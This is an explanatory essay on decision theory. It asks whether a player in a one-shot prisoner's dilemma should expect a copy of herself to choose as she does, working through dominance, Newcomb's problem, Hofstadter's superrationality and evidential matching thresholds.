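# Should you expect a copy of yourself to reach the same conclusion as you?

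## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has a version in which a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. Each robber cares far more about his own freedom than about his partner's. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, both get token sentences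 on a firearms charge.

Much of the writing on the game is about how selfish players might come to cooperate, for instance because they will meet again and can punish each other. A smaller literature, mostly in philosophy, is about a player who has no such means of securing cooperation but knows that the other player thinks exactly as she does. Decision theorists, who study what makes a choice rational, have disagreed since 1969 about whether she should expect the other to choose as she does and, if so, whether that gives her a reason to cooperate.

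### The payoffs and the case for defecting

Numbers show the structure better than prison sentences do. Call keeping silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting", and let a player's score depend on the two choices like this:

| A player's own score | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

The other player faces the same table. The scores stand for everything a player cares about, so if she would feel guilty about defecting, her scores already include that guilt. The two play once, neither sees the other's move before choosing, and nothing that happens afterwards depends on how they played.

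If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 3. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Defecting scores higher in both cases, so game theorists say that it *dominates* cooperating. Under the dominance principle, one should take an act that does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. A player can follow this principle without guessing the other's move or knowing the other's payoffs.

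The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and score 1 each, when they would have scored 3 each if both had cooperated. Neither can do better by switching alone, because a player who cooperates while the other defects drops from 1 to 0.

### Replacing the stranger with a copy

Now suppose the other player is a copy, meaning someone with the same inputs and the same decision procedure (the whole process that leads from information to choice). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes two players who reason the same way from the same considerations, and who both know this. They choose in separate rooms without communicating, and neither choice causally affects the other.

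The copy still has interests of its own. Each player cares only about her own score, even though the two are alike in every way that matters to the choice. If both cared about their combined score, there would be no dilemma, because cooperating would dominate. It would give a total of 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator, and 5 rather than 2 against a defector.

The case goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay on rational choice includes a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, credits him with it. Philosophers still mostly speak of "twins", though these twins are imaginary and much more alike than any real siblings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses "replicas" instead, partly because psychologists have also run the game with real twins.

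When the other player is a copy, there is an argument for cooperating that conflicts with the dominance argument without refuting any of its steps, and each argument looks sound on its own. If both players run the same procedure on the same inputs, it seems impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects. That would rule out the scores of 5 and 0, leaving 3 each if both cooperate or 1 each if both defect, so cooperating would be better. But the dominance argument still applies, because the copy will either cooperate or defect, nothing the player does will change which, and she scores more by defecting in both cases.

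### Evidence without influence

One fact can be evidence for another without causing it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of people who fly business class, who are generally richer than people who fly economy. If a stranger flies business class, that is evidence that they are rich, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich.

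Conditional probability measures this sort of evidence. The probability of A given B is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability that B is true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is not zero.

Suppose an airline has 1,000 passengers, of whom 100 are rich. Fifty passengers fly business class, and 30 of them are rich. The probability that a randomly chosen passenger is rich is 0.1. Given that the passenger flies business class, the probability is 0.03 divided by 0.05, or 0.6. The calculation uses no information about causes, so the result would be the same whether wealth led people to buy the tickets, the tickets somehow produced wealth, or some third thing caused both.

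A person's own acts can also be evidence in this way. Nozick described such a case in a letter that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in *Scientific American*. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and any child of S will die of it too. T did not have the gene, which also inclines people towards scholarly life. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the disease. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice cannot alter who his father is. He also cautioned that a clear case does not settle a harder one merely by resembling it. Anyone who offers the parallel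 must also explain why one case is clear and the other is not.

Dominance reasoning itself can also go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she therefore should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as unrelated to studying. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the student is 90 percent confident of passing if she studies and 20 percent confident if she does not. With numbers like these, the extra fun of an idle week can easily fail to make up for the lower chance of passing.

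So a player can safely rely on dominance only when the possibilities listed across the top of the table are independent of her act. This independence can be causal or probabilistic. Passing the exam depends on studying in both senses, because studying helps to cause a pass and is also evidence of one. A copy's choice is causally independent of the player's, because the two have no contact, but it is not probabilistically independent, because the copy is likely to cooperate given that the player cooperates and unlikely to given that she defects. Much of the dispute is over which kind of independence a player needs before she may rely on dominance.

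### Newcomb's problem

The same clash appears in a puzzle that Nozick published in the same essay and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if she was forecast to take that box alone. By dominance she should take both, since she gets an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. Yet people who take only the opaque box almost always get $1 million, while those who take both almost always get $1,000. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the puzzle, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both, according to the letter that Gardner printed. The rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Lewis later argued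 that this puzzle and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem.

### What "the same conclusion" can mean

The claim that a copy will "reach the same conclusion" may mean that both players perform the same act, that they go through the same reasoning, or that they judge the same act to be rational, whether or not they then perform it.

Two players can make the same choice for different reasons and with different beliefs about what is rational. Suppose one defects because defecting dominates, while the other thinks cooperating is rational but defects out of spite. They get the same scores as two defectors who agree about everything. Lewis notes in a footnote that partners may be alike because they are both rational or because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. Matching behaviour also reveals little about the thinking behind it in real twins. They cooperate more often than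 strangers do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but nobody seems to have suggested that they do so by reasoning that, because they are alike, they will make the same choice.

Two players can also agree on what is rational without sharing their reasons or acting alike. Suppose both think defecting is rational, one because of dominance and the other, who has never heard of dominance, simply because she wants to rule out the score of 0. The first defects, but the second loses her nerve and cooperates.

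It is a little harder to find players who share their reasoning but not their verdict or act, because the same steps from the same starting point normally lead to the same conclusion. But if two players each resolve to do whatever their old teacher would have called rational, and their teachers disagreed, they will use the same method and still reach different verdicts and act differently, because their inputs differ. Players can also share both reasoning and verdict but act differently. If both judge the choice a toss-up and each flips a coin, their acts will match only half the time. The definition of a copy therefore includes inputs as well as procedure, and the inputs have to include the result of any coin flip. Under that definition, barring a malfunction, a copy matches the player in act, reasoning and verdict.

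The players' scores depend only on what they do. To predict her own score, a player needs to know whether her copy will act as she does. If the copy reasons as she does and reaches the same conclusion, that is evidence that it will, and the evidence is stronger the more reliably the players act on their conclusions.

### Two questions and four views

"She will do what I do, so I should cooperate" combines two claims, and a player can accept either without the other. One is the prediction that both players will make the same choice. Call the probability that the player assigns to this the matching probability. For an exact copy it is close to 1, because the case is described that way. For anyone else, the player has to estimate it. In one example in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a prisoner is 80 percent confident that her partner, who resembles her in some ways, will choose whatever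 she chooses.

The other claim is about what the player should do given the prediction, and no matching probability settles it by itself. Lewis thought it rational for prisoners to defect "no matter how certain they may be that they will decide alike", so he could accept the prediction and still deny that it was any reason to cooperate. Someone else might think that facing a true copy would be an excellent reason to cooperate, but that no human stranger is close to being one. That person and Lewis would both defect against a stranger, but they would disagree about whether to cooperate with a copy.

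Four views give different accounts of how the prediction bears on the choice.

- According to the symmetry argument, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous, equally rational players in the same position must choose alike, so each should pick the better of the two matching outcomes. The argument starts from a shared verdict about what is rational.
- Evidential decision theorists hold that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. They cooperate with a copy because cooperating is strong evidence that the copy cooperates too, and they do not mind where the correlation between the acts comes from.
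- Causal decision theorists hold that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. They expect the copy to match them, and they defect.
- Functional decision theorists such as Yudkowsky and Soares hold that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. They cooperate with a copy because the two share their reasoning, and a mere statistical tendency to act alike would not be enough.

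## The argument that equally rational players must choose alike

The symmetry argument applies even to players who are not copies and who differ in upbringing, temperament and taste, as long as both are fully rational, face the same choice and know this. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces it to a 1966 book by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who did not argue for it strongly and later favoured a different solution to the dilemma. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a version in 1977 and again in 1985. Hofstadter brought it to a much larger audience in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, which *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985) reprints with later comments.

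In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Both players are fully rational, they have the same options, payoffs and information, and both know all of this.
2. Reason gives one answer to the question of what to do.
3. A fully rational player finds that answer and acts on it.
4. So the players will make the same choice. Either both cooperate or both defect.
5. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.
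6. So each should cooperate.

Hofstadter explains why the choices match by comparing the players to two pupils, a girl in New Hampshire and a boy in California, who are each dividing 507 by 13. Both get 39 without communicating. Before she finishes, the girl can say that if the answer turns out to be 49, the boy will write 49 too, and likewise for 39. Hofstadter thinks "if I choose C, then everyone will" is true in the same way. The claim sounds like magic only because of the word "choose". Pupils work out the answer rather than choosing it, and he thinks ideal players work out their move too.

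He calls such players superrational. Each must be rational, count on the others to be rational, count on them to count on everyone else, and so on. By his explicitly recursive definition, superrational thinkers take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers.

### The letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter tried the argument out on twenty friends, with prize money from *Scientific American*. He wrote to each of them and asked for one choice, C or D, which would count as that friend's move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs for each pairing were the familiar $5, $3, $1 and $0. The friends were to telephone their answers on the day his letter came, give a reason, and consult nobody. He told them to make as much money as they could for themselves, without caring whether they beat the others or hoping to share the winnings later.

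Whatever the others do, a defector earns more than she would have earned by cooperating, but everyone earns more as the number of cooperators rises:

| Cooperators among the twenty | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $57 | – |
| 19 | $54 | $95 |
| 11 | $30 | $63 |
| 6 | $15 | $43 |
| 0 | – | $19 |

He hoped that everyone would send C and expected that a majority would. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15.

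Several defectors gave the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the choice to two buttons, one of which always pays more, and opened his call with "Okay, Hofstadter, give me the $19!" Dorothy Denning said she would always do at least as well by defecting. Sidney Nagel had lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since nothing he did would affect anybody else's answer. Robert Axelrod, known for showing that cooperative strategies do well in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner, who had written about Newcomb's problem for the same magazine, called it a "horrible dilemma" and defected with a sigh.

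The cooperators also disappointed Hofstadter, who complained that they had given the right answer for the wrong reasons. None of the reasons he quotes for cooperating is the symmetry argument. Chris Morgan flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be tricked into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than be the swindler who sold it. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Peter Denning, Dorothy's husband, also cooperated, though Hofstadter had predicted the opposite choice for each of them.

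Scott Buresh came closest to it. He assumed that everyone went through the same mental process as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of the players would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that he would make about three times as much by defecting against six or seven cooperators, so he defected. He used himself as evidence about the others but didn't see this as a reason to cooperate. Hofstadter replied that any such calculation favours defecting, however many cooperators one assumes, because it treats the others' answers as independent of one's own. He thought Buresh should have asked what everyone would do after making the same calculation.

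The result is poor evidence about ideal reasoners. The players were bright friends of Hofstadter's, and most of their reasons mixed calculation with regret, pride or confusion. He later wished he had told them that all the players were very rational and that they should ignore guilt and morality. But the result does show that being intelligent people facing the same problem is a weak basis for expecting the same choice. Two players drawn at random from the twenty would have chosen alike about 56 percent of the time, not much more often than two coin tosses match.

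### Same reasoning, different acts

Sometimes ideal reasoners should not all do the same thing. In the same column, Hofstadter describes the Platonia dilemma, named after an imaginary oil trillionaire who writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. Each may send a free telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender gets a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The players aren't allowed to find out who the others are or to share the prize.

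If all twenty reason their way to "send", nobody wins. If all twenty reason their way to "don't send", nobody wins either. So neither act can be the one right answer for everybody. But a player can also roll a die and let the roll decide, and all twenty can reason their way to the same die. Suppose each sends a telegram with probability *p*. The chance that one particular player sends and the other nineteen hold back is *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹. Any of the twenty could be the lone sender, so

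P(exactly one telegram) = 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹.

The chance of exactly one telegram is largest when *p* is 1/20, so each player should roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen face comes up. That chance is then (19/20)¹⁹, or about 0.377. No telegram arrives about 36 percent of the time, and two or more arrive about 26 percent of the time. Each player has a chance of nearly 2 percent of becoming a billionaire. With more players and correspondingly larger dice, the chance of exactly one telegram falls towards 1/*e*, about 0.368.

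Here the players share a probability of acting but may act differently, so the step from "reason gives one answer" to "the players will do the same thing" needs amending. The plan even requires a difference between them, since their dice must fall independently. Twenty exact copies, with the same inputs down to the roll of the die, would all send or all hold back, so none of them could ever win.

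An obvious objection is that a player whose roll means she should hold back might as well send a telegram anyway, since she is certain to win nothing if she holds back and loses nothing by sending. Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. He suggests that anyone who doubts her willpower imagine a button that rolls the die and acts on the result at once. The objection is the dominance argument again. A player who rejects that argument in the prisoner's dilemma because everyone else would reason the same way has the same reason to reject it here. If all the unlucky players sent telegrams, the prize would be lost.

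Randomising doesn't change the best shared policy in the standard prisoner's dilemma. If both players independently cooperate with the same probability *p*, each can expect a score of 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which rises to 3 at *p* = 1. But suppose that defecting against a cooperator scored 10 instead of 5. The expected score becomes 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*², which peaks at about 3.67 when *p* is 2/3. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the best shared policy is now to defect a third of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, certain cooperation is the best shared policy in a symmetric game only if its score is at least the average of the scores a defector and a cooperator get against each other. That average is 2.5 in the standard game and 5 in the altered one.

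Hofstadter ended the column by inviting readers to play a similar game with a real prize. In his Luring Lottery, the prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries, and anyone could claim any number of entries on a single postcard. He later guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. For that many players, the best shared policy was to roll a die with about 6,667 faces and send in one entry if a chosen face came up, which made the expected prize nearly $520,000. A few readers wrote to say that they had rolled a die and stayed out. More than 2,000 others entered, including 1,133 who asked for a single entry, 33 who asked for a million, and 14 who asked for a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol of zeros. Some filled their cards with definitions of numbers so large that he could not tell which was the largest. With so many entries claimed, the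 prize came to nothing. Many of the people who sent in enormous numbers seemed sure that they would win, apparently not expecting anyone else to think of the same trick.

### Does reason pick cooperation?

Hofstadter defends the claim that there is only one rational answer by saying that a valid argument must compel everyone, since otherwise reasoning would be a matter of taste. His friend Bob Wolf, a logician, disagreed. Wolf called the letter "a paradox with no rational solution" and said that he would therefore defect, because he did better that way. Hofstadter thought it outrageous to say "therefore" straight after denying that there was a rational answer. But Wolf's position is more coherent than Hofstadter suggests, because someone who has no idea what the others will rationally conclude can still see that defecting pays more whatever they do.

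Howard traces the difficulty to the word "rational". Game theorists usually assume that the players know each other to be rational, but the meaning of that assumption is unclear until someone says what a rational player does, and people dispute this in games like the prisoner's dilemma. The quotient of 507 and 13, by contrast, doesn't depend on what anyone expects anyone else to write. The girl can be certain that the boy will match her, but that doesn't help her do the division, and she doesn't find the answer by comparing what would happen if everyone wrote 39 with what would happen if everyone wrote 49. The player in the symmetry argument does use the expected match to find her answer. So the example of the pupils illustrates why two good reasoners would agree, but it doesn't support treating that agreement as a reason to choose one answer over the other.

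That step is the weak one, because mutual defection is just as symmetrical as mutual cooperation. A believer in dominance can agree that there is one rational answer and that both players will find it, but hold that the answer is "defect". Both players then defect and score 1 each. Mutual cooperation would have been better for both, but on this view it was never a possible outcome for two rational players, any more than 49 was a possible answer for two competent pupils. Symmetry rules out the scores of 5 and 0, but it leaves open which of the two remaining outcomes rational players will reach.

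Hofstadter argues that defecting undermines itself. Suppose you and your friend Jane have the same taste in music, and two concerts fall on the same evening. You would like to hear the better one yourself and have Jane report on the other. But the more her taste resembles yours, the more valuable her report would be and the less likely she is to go to the other concert. Similarly, a player who defects and hopes the others will cooperate is hoping that they won't follow her own reasoning.

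This argument works against a player who hopes to exploit the others, but many defectors have no such hope. Policansky asked for $19, which is what each player gets if everybody defects. Gardner said that to make the most money he would defect and expect the others to do so too. Both seem to have expected the others to choose as they did, and neither's reason for defecting depended on anyone else cooperating.

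A better reply to the believer in dominance is that the dominance argument makes no use of the players' knowledge that they will reason alike. It would give the same result against a stranger or a tossed coin. Whether the expected match between the players is relevant is what is in dispute, so it is a little quick to conclude that reason has already settled on defecting and that the players will therefore match by both defecting. I think this reply, which is in the spirit of Hofstadter's answer to Buresh, stops the believer in dominance from winning by default, but it does not establish that cooperating is rational.

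The argument also depends heavily on what the players know about each other. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Reiner (1995), in *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, examines the role of common knowledge in Davis's version, which was meant to show that reason prescribes cooperation under certain conditions. One difficulty is that common knowledge of rationality doesn't establish which choice is rational. If defecting is rational, the players will have common knowledge that both will defect. A defender of Davis can answer that the players' common knowledge of their symmetry is part of the problem, so we have to take it into account before we can determine which choice is rational.

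The other difficulty is that a little doubt is enough to upset such knowledge. Wolf devised a game in which twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that one should refrain, but Wolf said he would push. If each of the other nineteen independently has an 88 percent chance of refraining, all of them refrain only about 9 percent of the time, so pushing earns more on average. A player who notices herself wavering also has reason to think that the others, who reason as she does, are wavering too, which gives her more reason to push. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and he suspects that clever people are more prone to it than slow ones.

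### From "we will match" to "if I switched, so would she"

If the answer to a division problem is 39, two pupils who can divide will both write 39. But if one wrote 49 out of mischief, the other would still write 39. Critics of the symmetry argument think it confuses the claim that two players will choose alike with the claim that if one chose differently, the other would too. The first claim may be true, but a player deciding what to do needs to know what would happen if she chose differently.

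Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, objects that the decision to keep silent is unstable. Suppose a prisoner, Andrea, follows the symmetry argument and expects that she and her partner Bryan will both keep silent and each spend a year in prison. She would go free if she confessed, and nothing she does affects Bryan's choice, so she abandons her decision to keep silent as soon as she considers confessing.

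Hofstadter anticipated this. He asks the reader to imagine that the other players' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes. Suppose they hold answers to the division problem, and you are about to seal "49" in yours when you discover your mistake and change it to "39". You stop believing that the other envelopes contain 49, but you don't imagine that your correction changed what is in them. Likewise, if some argument persuades Andrea to confess at the last minute, she should expect that it has persuaded Bryan too. Collins lets her change her mind and still believe that Bryan will keep silent, although she based that belief on the assumption that he reasons as she does.

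Hofstadter's argument doesn't require one player's switch to cause the other's. But he concedes in his reply that the contents of the envelopes are fixed, and whatever they are, defecting pays more. He thinks a player should be guided by what she can infer about the envelopes from her own choice, while Collins thinks she should be guided by what that choice can change.

The economist Ken Binmore calls the argument the fallacy of the twins, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his 1994 book for an extended rebuttal. He objects to ruling out the unequal outcomes first and then letting each player pick her favourite from those left. Two rational players in a symmetrical game may well make the same move, but that results from each finding her best move while free to make any. Binmore's view of payoffs also makes cooperating look close to contradictory. In a passage quoted in Bonanno's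 *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, he explains that giving a player a larger payoff for defecting against a cooperator just means that she would defect if she knew the other was going to cooperate.

A defender of the argument can accept that account of payoffs and still resist the conclusion. The table shows what a player would do if she knew the other's move, but a player facing someone who reasons like her does not know it yet. Getting from "she would defect if she knew he was cooperating, and also if she knew he was defecting" to "she should defect now" requires the dominance principle, which the two sides disagree about. The complaint about the order of the steps is harder to answer, because a player who rules out the unequal outcomes needs a reason to think that if she departed from the expected choice, the other player would too.

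Howard built a model in which she has such a ground. Computer programs play the game once against each opponent, and each can read its opponent's code. One program, called MIRROR, cooperates if that code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Howard shows that such a program can be written, and that in a field of five MIRRORs and five unconditional defectors, each MIRROR scores 13 and each defector 9 (with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0). Anyone who replaced a MIRROR with a defecting program would lose the cooperation of the other MIRRORs, because its code would no longer match theirs. This vindicates cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. Prisoners in separate cells can't inspect each other, so the result supports the original argument less than Howard suggests when he calls the two very similar.

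Bonanno asks whether it is irrational to believe "if I cooperate, so will the other, and if I defect, so will the other". He starts with a modest definition of a rational choice as one that is best given the player's preferences and beliefs. By that standard, people who sold their homes because they believed the world would end in May 2011 acted rationally, and so does a player who cooperates because she believes the other player's choice will match hers. To call her irrational, a critic has to find fault with the belief itself. The usual way is to require that a player keep her beliefs about the other's act unchanged when she considers a different act of her own. Bonanno shows that game theorists often build this requirement into their definitions of rationality without defending it. When they do defend it, they appeal to the players' causal independence.

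Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green, whose work Bonanno summarises, separate what a player believes possible from what is causally possible. Even if she is certain that the other player will choose as she does, outcomes in which their choices differ may remain causally possible, and causal decision theorists think she has to consider them. But Bicchieri and Green also think the laws of nature could make the players' choices match without either choice affecting the other. They point to quantum mechanics, where measurements on two distant particles can give correlated results although neither seems to influence the other. They acknowledge that applying this to people's choices may be controversial.

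The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed a less exotic possibility, that the two choices have a common cause. Game theorists already accept this kind of reasoning when a player is thinking about other people. Bonanno quotes an example from Robert Aumann in which a player knows that two others went to the same business school but doesn't know what the school teaches. She can reasonably expect them to act alike, even though she can't say how they will act and doesn't think that either affects the other. Bonanno concludes that the belief "if I cooperate, so will the other" may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational.

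The third player, however, only observes the two correlated choices, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma makes one of them, and it is not obvious that she may treat her own choice as a clue in the same way. Hofstadter describes his solution as "a benign circle of logic", in which the more convinced a player is of her move, the surer she should be that the others will make it. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a principle to block paradoxical self-referring reasoning of this sort, by analogy with the logic of truth, and uses it to discuss the prisoner's dilemma.

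Bonanno's conclusion is also too weak for the symmetry argument, which requires that every rational player must expect a match whichever way she chooses. He shows only that a rational player may expect one. The grounds for expecting a match, such as shared schooling or a shared program, are facts about particular players, and two perfectly rational people may share none of them.

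## The evidential view: one's own choice as evidence about the other's

A player who follows evidential decision theory needs to estimate only how likely the other player is to cooperate if she herself cooperates, and how likely if she defects. She can base these estimates on anything she has reason to believe about the two of them, such as a shared upbringing, a shared program or how earlier pairs like them chose. Evidential decision theorists therefore don't have to prove that rational players must choose alike.

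The theory's standard form comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. Arif Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), puts its advice in one line: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." An act's value, on this view, is how welcome it would be to learn that one was going to perform it. To calculate this, a player takes her score in each possible state of the world, weights it by the probability of that state given the act, and adds up the results:

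V(act) = P(state 1 | act) × score in state 1 + P(state 2 | act) × score in state 2 + …

Because the probabilities can differ from one act to another, the formula avoids the mistake of the student who saw no point in studying. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns a value of 1 to passing after a dull week of study, 5 to passing after an idle week, −8 to failing after study and −2 to failing after idling. Idling scores higher whether she passes or fails. But her chance of passing is 90 percent if she studies and 20 percent if she doesn't, so studying has an expected value of 0.1 and idling −0.6.

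An exact copy is certain to make the same choice as the player, whichever she makes. Her expected payoff is therefore 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she cooperates.

### How sure of a match

Most partners are not exact copies, so it helps to know how high the matching probability has to be. Game theorists call the four scores T (the temptation to defect against a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's score for cooperating with a defector). In the standard game these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If *p* is the matching probability, whichever act the player chooses, then

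V(cooperate) = *p*R + (1 − *p*)S

V(defect) = *p*P + (1 − *p*)T.

Cooperating is worth more when *p*(R − P) is greater than (1 − *p*)(T − S), which is to say when

*p* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

For the standard payoffs the threshold is 5/(5 + 2), or 5/7, which is about 0.71.

| Matching probability | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | Defect |
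| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.0 | Cooperate |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

In any prisoner's dilemma T − S is larger than R − P, so the threshold is always above one half, and how far above depends on the stakes. If defecting against a cooperator scored 10 instead of 5, a player would need to be more than 83 percent sure of a match to cooperate. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a prisoner is 80 percent confident of matching her partner. She faces 5 years if both confess, 1 year if both keep silent, 8 years if only she keeps silent and none if only she confesses. Her threshold is two thirds. She can expect 2.4 years if she keeps silent and 4 if she confesses, so by Jeffrey's formula she should keep silent.

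The threshold also follows from treating defection as a bet that the two players will choose differently. Compared with cooperating, defecting loses 2 points if their choices match (1 instead of 3) and gains 5 if they don't (5 instead of 0), so the bet is worth making only if the chance of a mismatch is greater than 2 in 7. With an exact copy that chance is zero, so defecting loses 2 points.

A believer in dominance will object that the gain of 5 comes from comparing defecting against a cooperator with cooperating against a defector, so the opponent's move changes too. She would hold that move fixed, and then defecting gains 2 or 1, depending on the move. Both sets of figures come from the same payoff table, but the evidential decision theorist compares the acts given a match and given a mismatch, while the believer in dominance compares them for each move the opponent could make.

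Cooperating is a gamble too. At a matching probability of 0.75, a cooperator scores 0 one time in four and averages only a quarter of a point more than a defector, who never scores less than 1. A small overestimate of that probability would erase the advantage. Someone who wanted to maximize her worst possible score would defect unless she was certain of a match. The formula has no separate allowance for this kind of caution, because the scores are supposed to include how much the player minds each result.

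### Why trust is not enough

A single matching probability assumes that a match is equally likely whichever act the player chooses. It need not be. Let *a* be the probability that the other cooperates given that she cooperates, and *b* the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 3*a*. Defecting is worth 5*b* + (1 − *b*), or 1 + 4*b*. So she should cooperate if

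3*a* > 1 + 4*b*.

Suppose she is 95 percent sure that her partner will cooperate whatever she does. Then cooperating is worth 2.85 and defecting 4.8, so she should defect. Now suppose she thinks there is an even chance that he cooperates if she does, but only a 5 percent chance if she doesn't. Cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 1.2, so she should cooperate, even though she trusts him much less. A larger gap between *a* and *b* favours cooperating, whereas trust that doesn't depend on her own act raises the value of defecting more than that of cooperating. With these payoffs, the gap has to be more than (1 + *b*)/3 for cooperating to be better. The required gap grows as *b* rises, and once *b* reaches one half, no value of *a* is high enough.

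A gap like this can have an ordinary cause. Suppose two players know they come from the same town, but not which of two equally likely towns it is. In one town 90 percent of people cooperate, and in the other 10 percent do. A player who cooperates is probably from the more cooperative town, and so is her partner. This makes *a* 0.82 and *b* 0.18, so cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72. But if she learns which town they are from, her choice gives her no further evidence about her partner's. Then *a* and *b* are both 0.9 if it is the more cooperative town and both 0.1 if it is the other, and she should defect in either case.

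Hofstadter's friend Scott Buresh expected about a third of the players to cooperate, so he in effect set *a* and *b* both at one third. With those values, an evidential decision theorist would also defect.

That experiment also shows why an overall rate of matching is a poor guide. Two players drawn at random from the twenty would match about 56 percent of the time, but mainly because most people defected. The other nineteen players included five cooperators if one was a cooperator oneself, and six if one was a defector. Someone who knew only the tally would therefore put *a* at 0.26 and *b* at 0.32. Because *a* is smaller than *b*, her own cooperation would be very weak evidence that another player had defected.

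### The other prisoner as a predictor

Lewis argued that a player in a prisoner's dilemma with someone like herself faces Newcomb's problem, and he rewrote the dilemma with Newcomb's sums of money to show this. Each of two prisoners may take or leave $1,000 in a transparent box. If one leaves the money, the other gets $1 million.

| A prisoner's own winnings | Partner leaves his thousand | Partner takes his thousand |
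|---|---|---|
| He leaves his thousand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| He takes his thousand | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which taking the money counts as defecting. Each prisoner is offered a thousand dollars and may also get a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he gets the million. The same is true of the player in Newcomb's problem. The only apparent difference is that the prisoner's million depends on what his partner does, while the player's depends on what someone predicts she will do. Lewis removes this difference in stages.

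1. The prediction need not come before the choice. What matters is that the choice can't affect it, so it could come at the same moment or even later.
2. Nobody need form a belief about what the player will do. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result could support a prediction, and a machine could run the whole thing.
3. The best such process is simulation. One builds a replica of the player, puts it in a replica of her situation and sees whether it takes the thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of beads on an abacus.
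4. The replica can be a poor one. Even a crude replica may predict her choice a little better than chance.
5. The easiest replica to find is another person facing the same choice, such as a fellow prisoner.

So each prisoner's choice can serve as the prediction in the other's Newcomb problem. Lewis also calculated how good a predictor the partner has to be before evidential reasoning and dominance conflict. He averaged the probability that the partner's choice matches the player's given that the player takes the thousand, and the probability that it matches given that the player leaves it. This average has to exceed (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005. The general threshold derived above gives the same figure for Lewis's payoffs.

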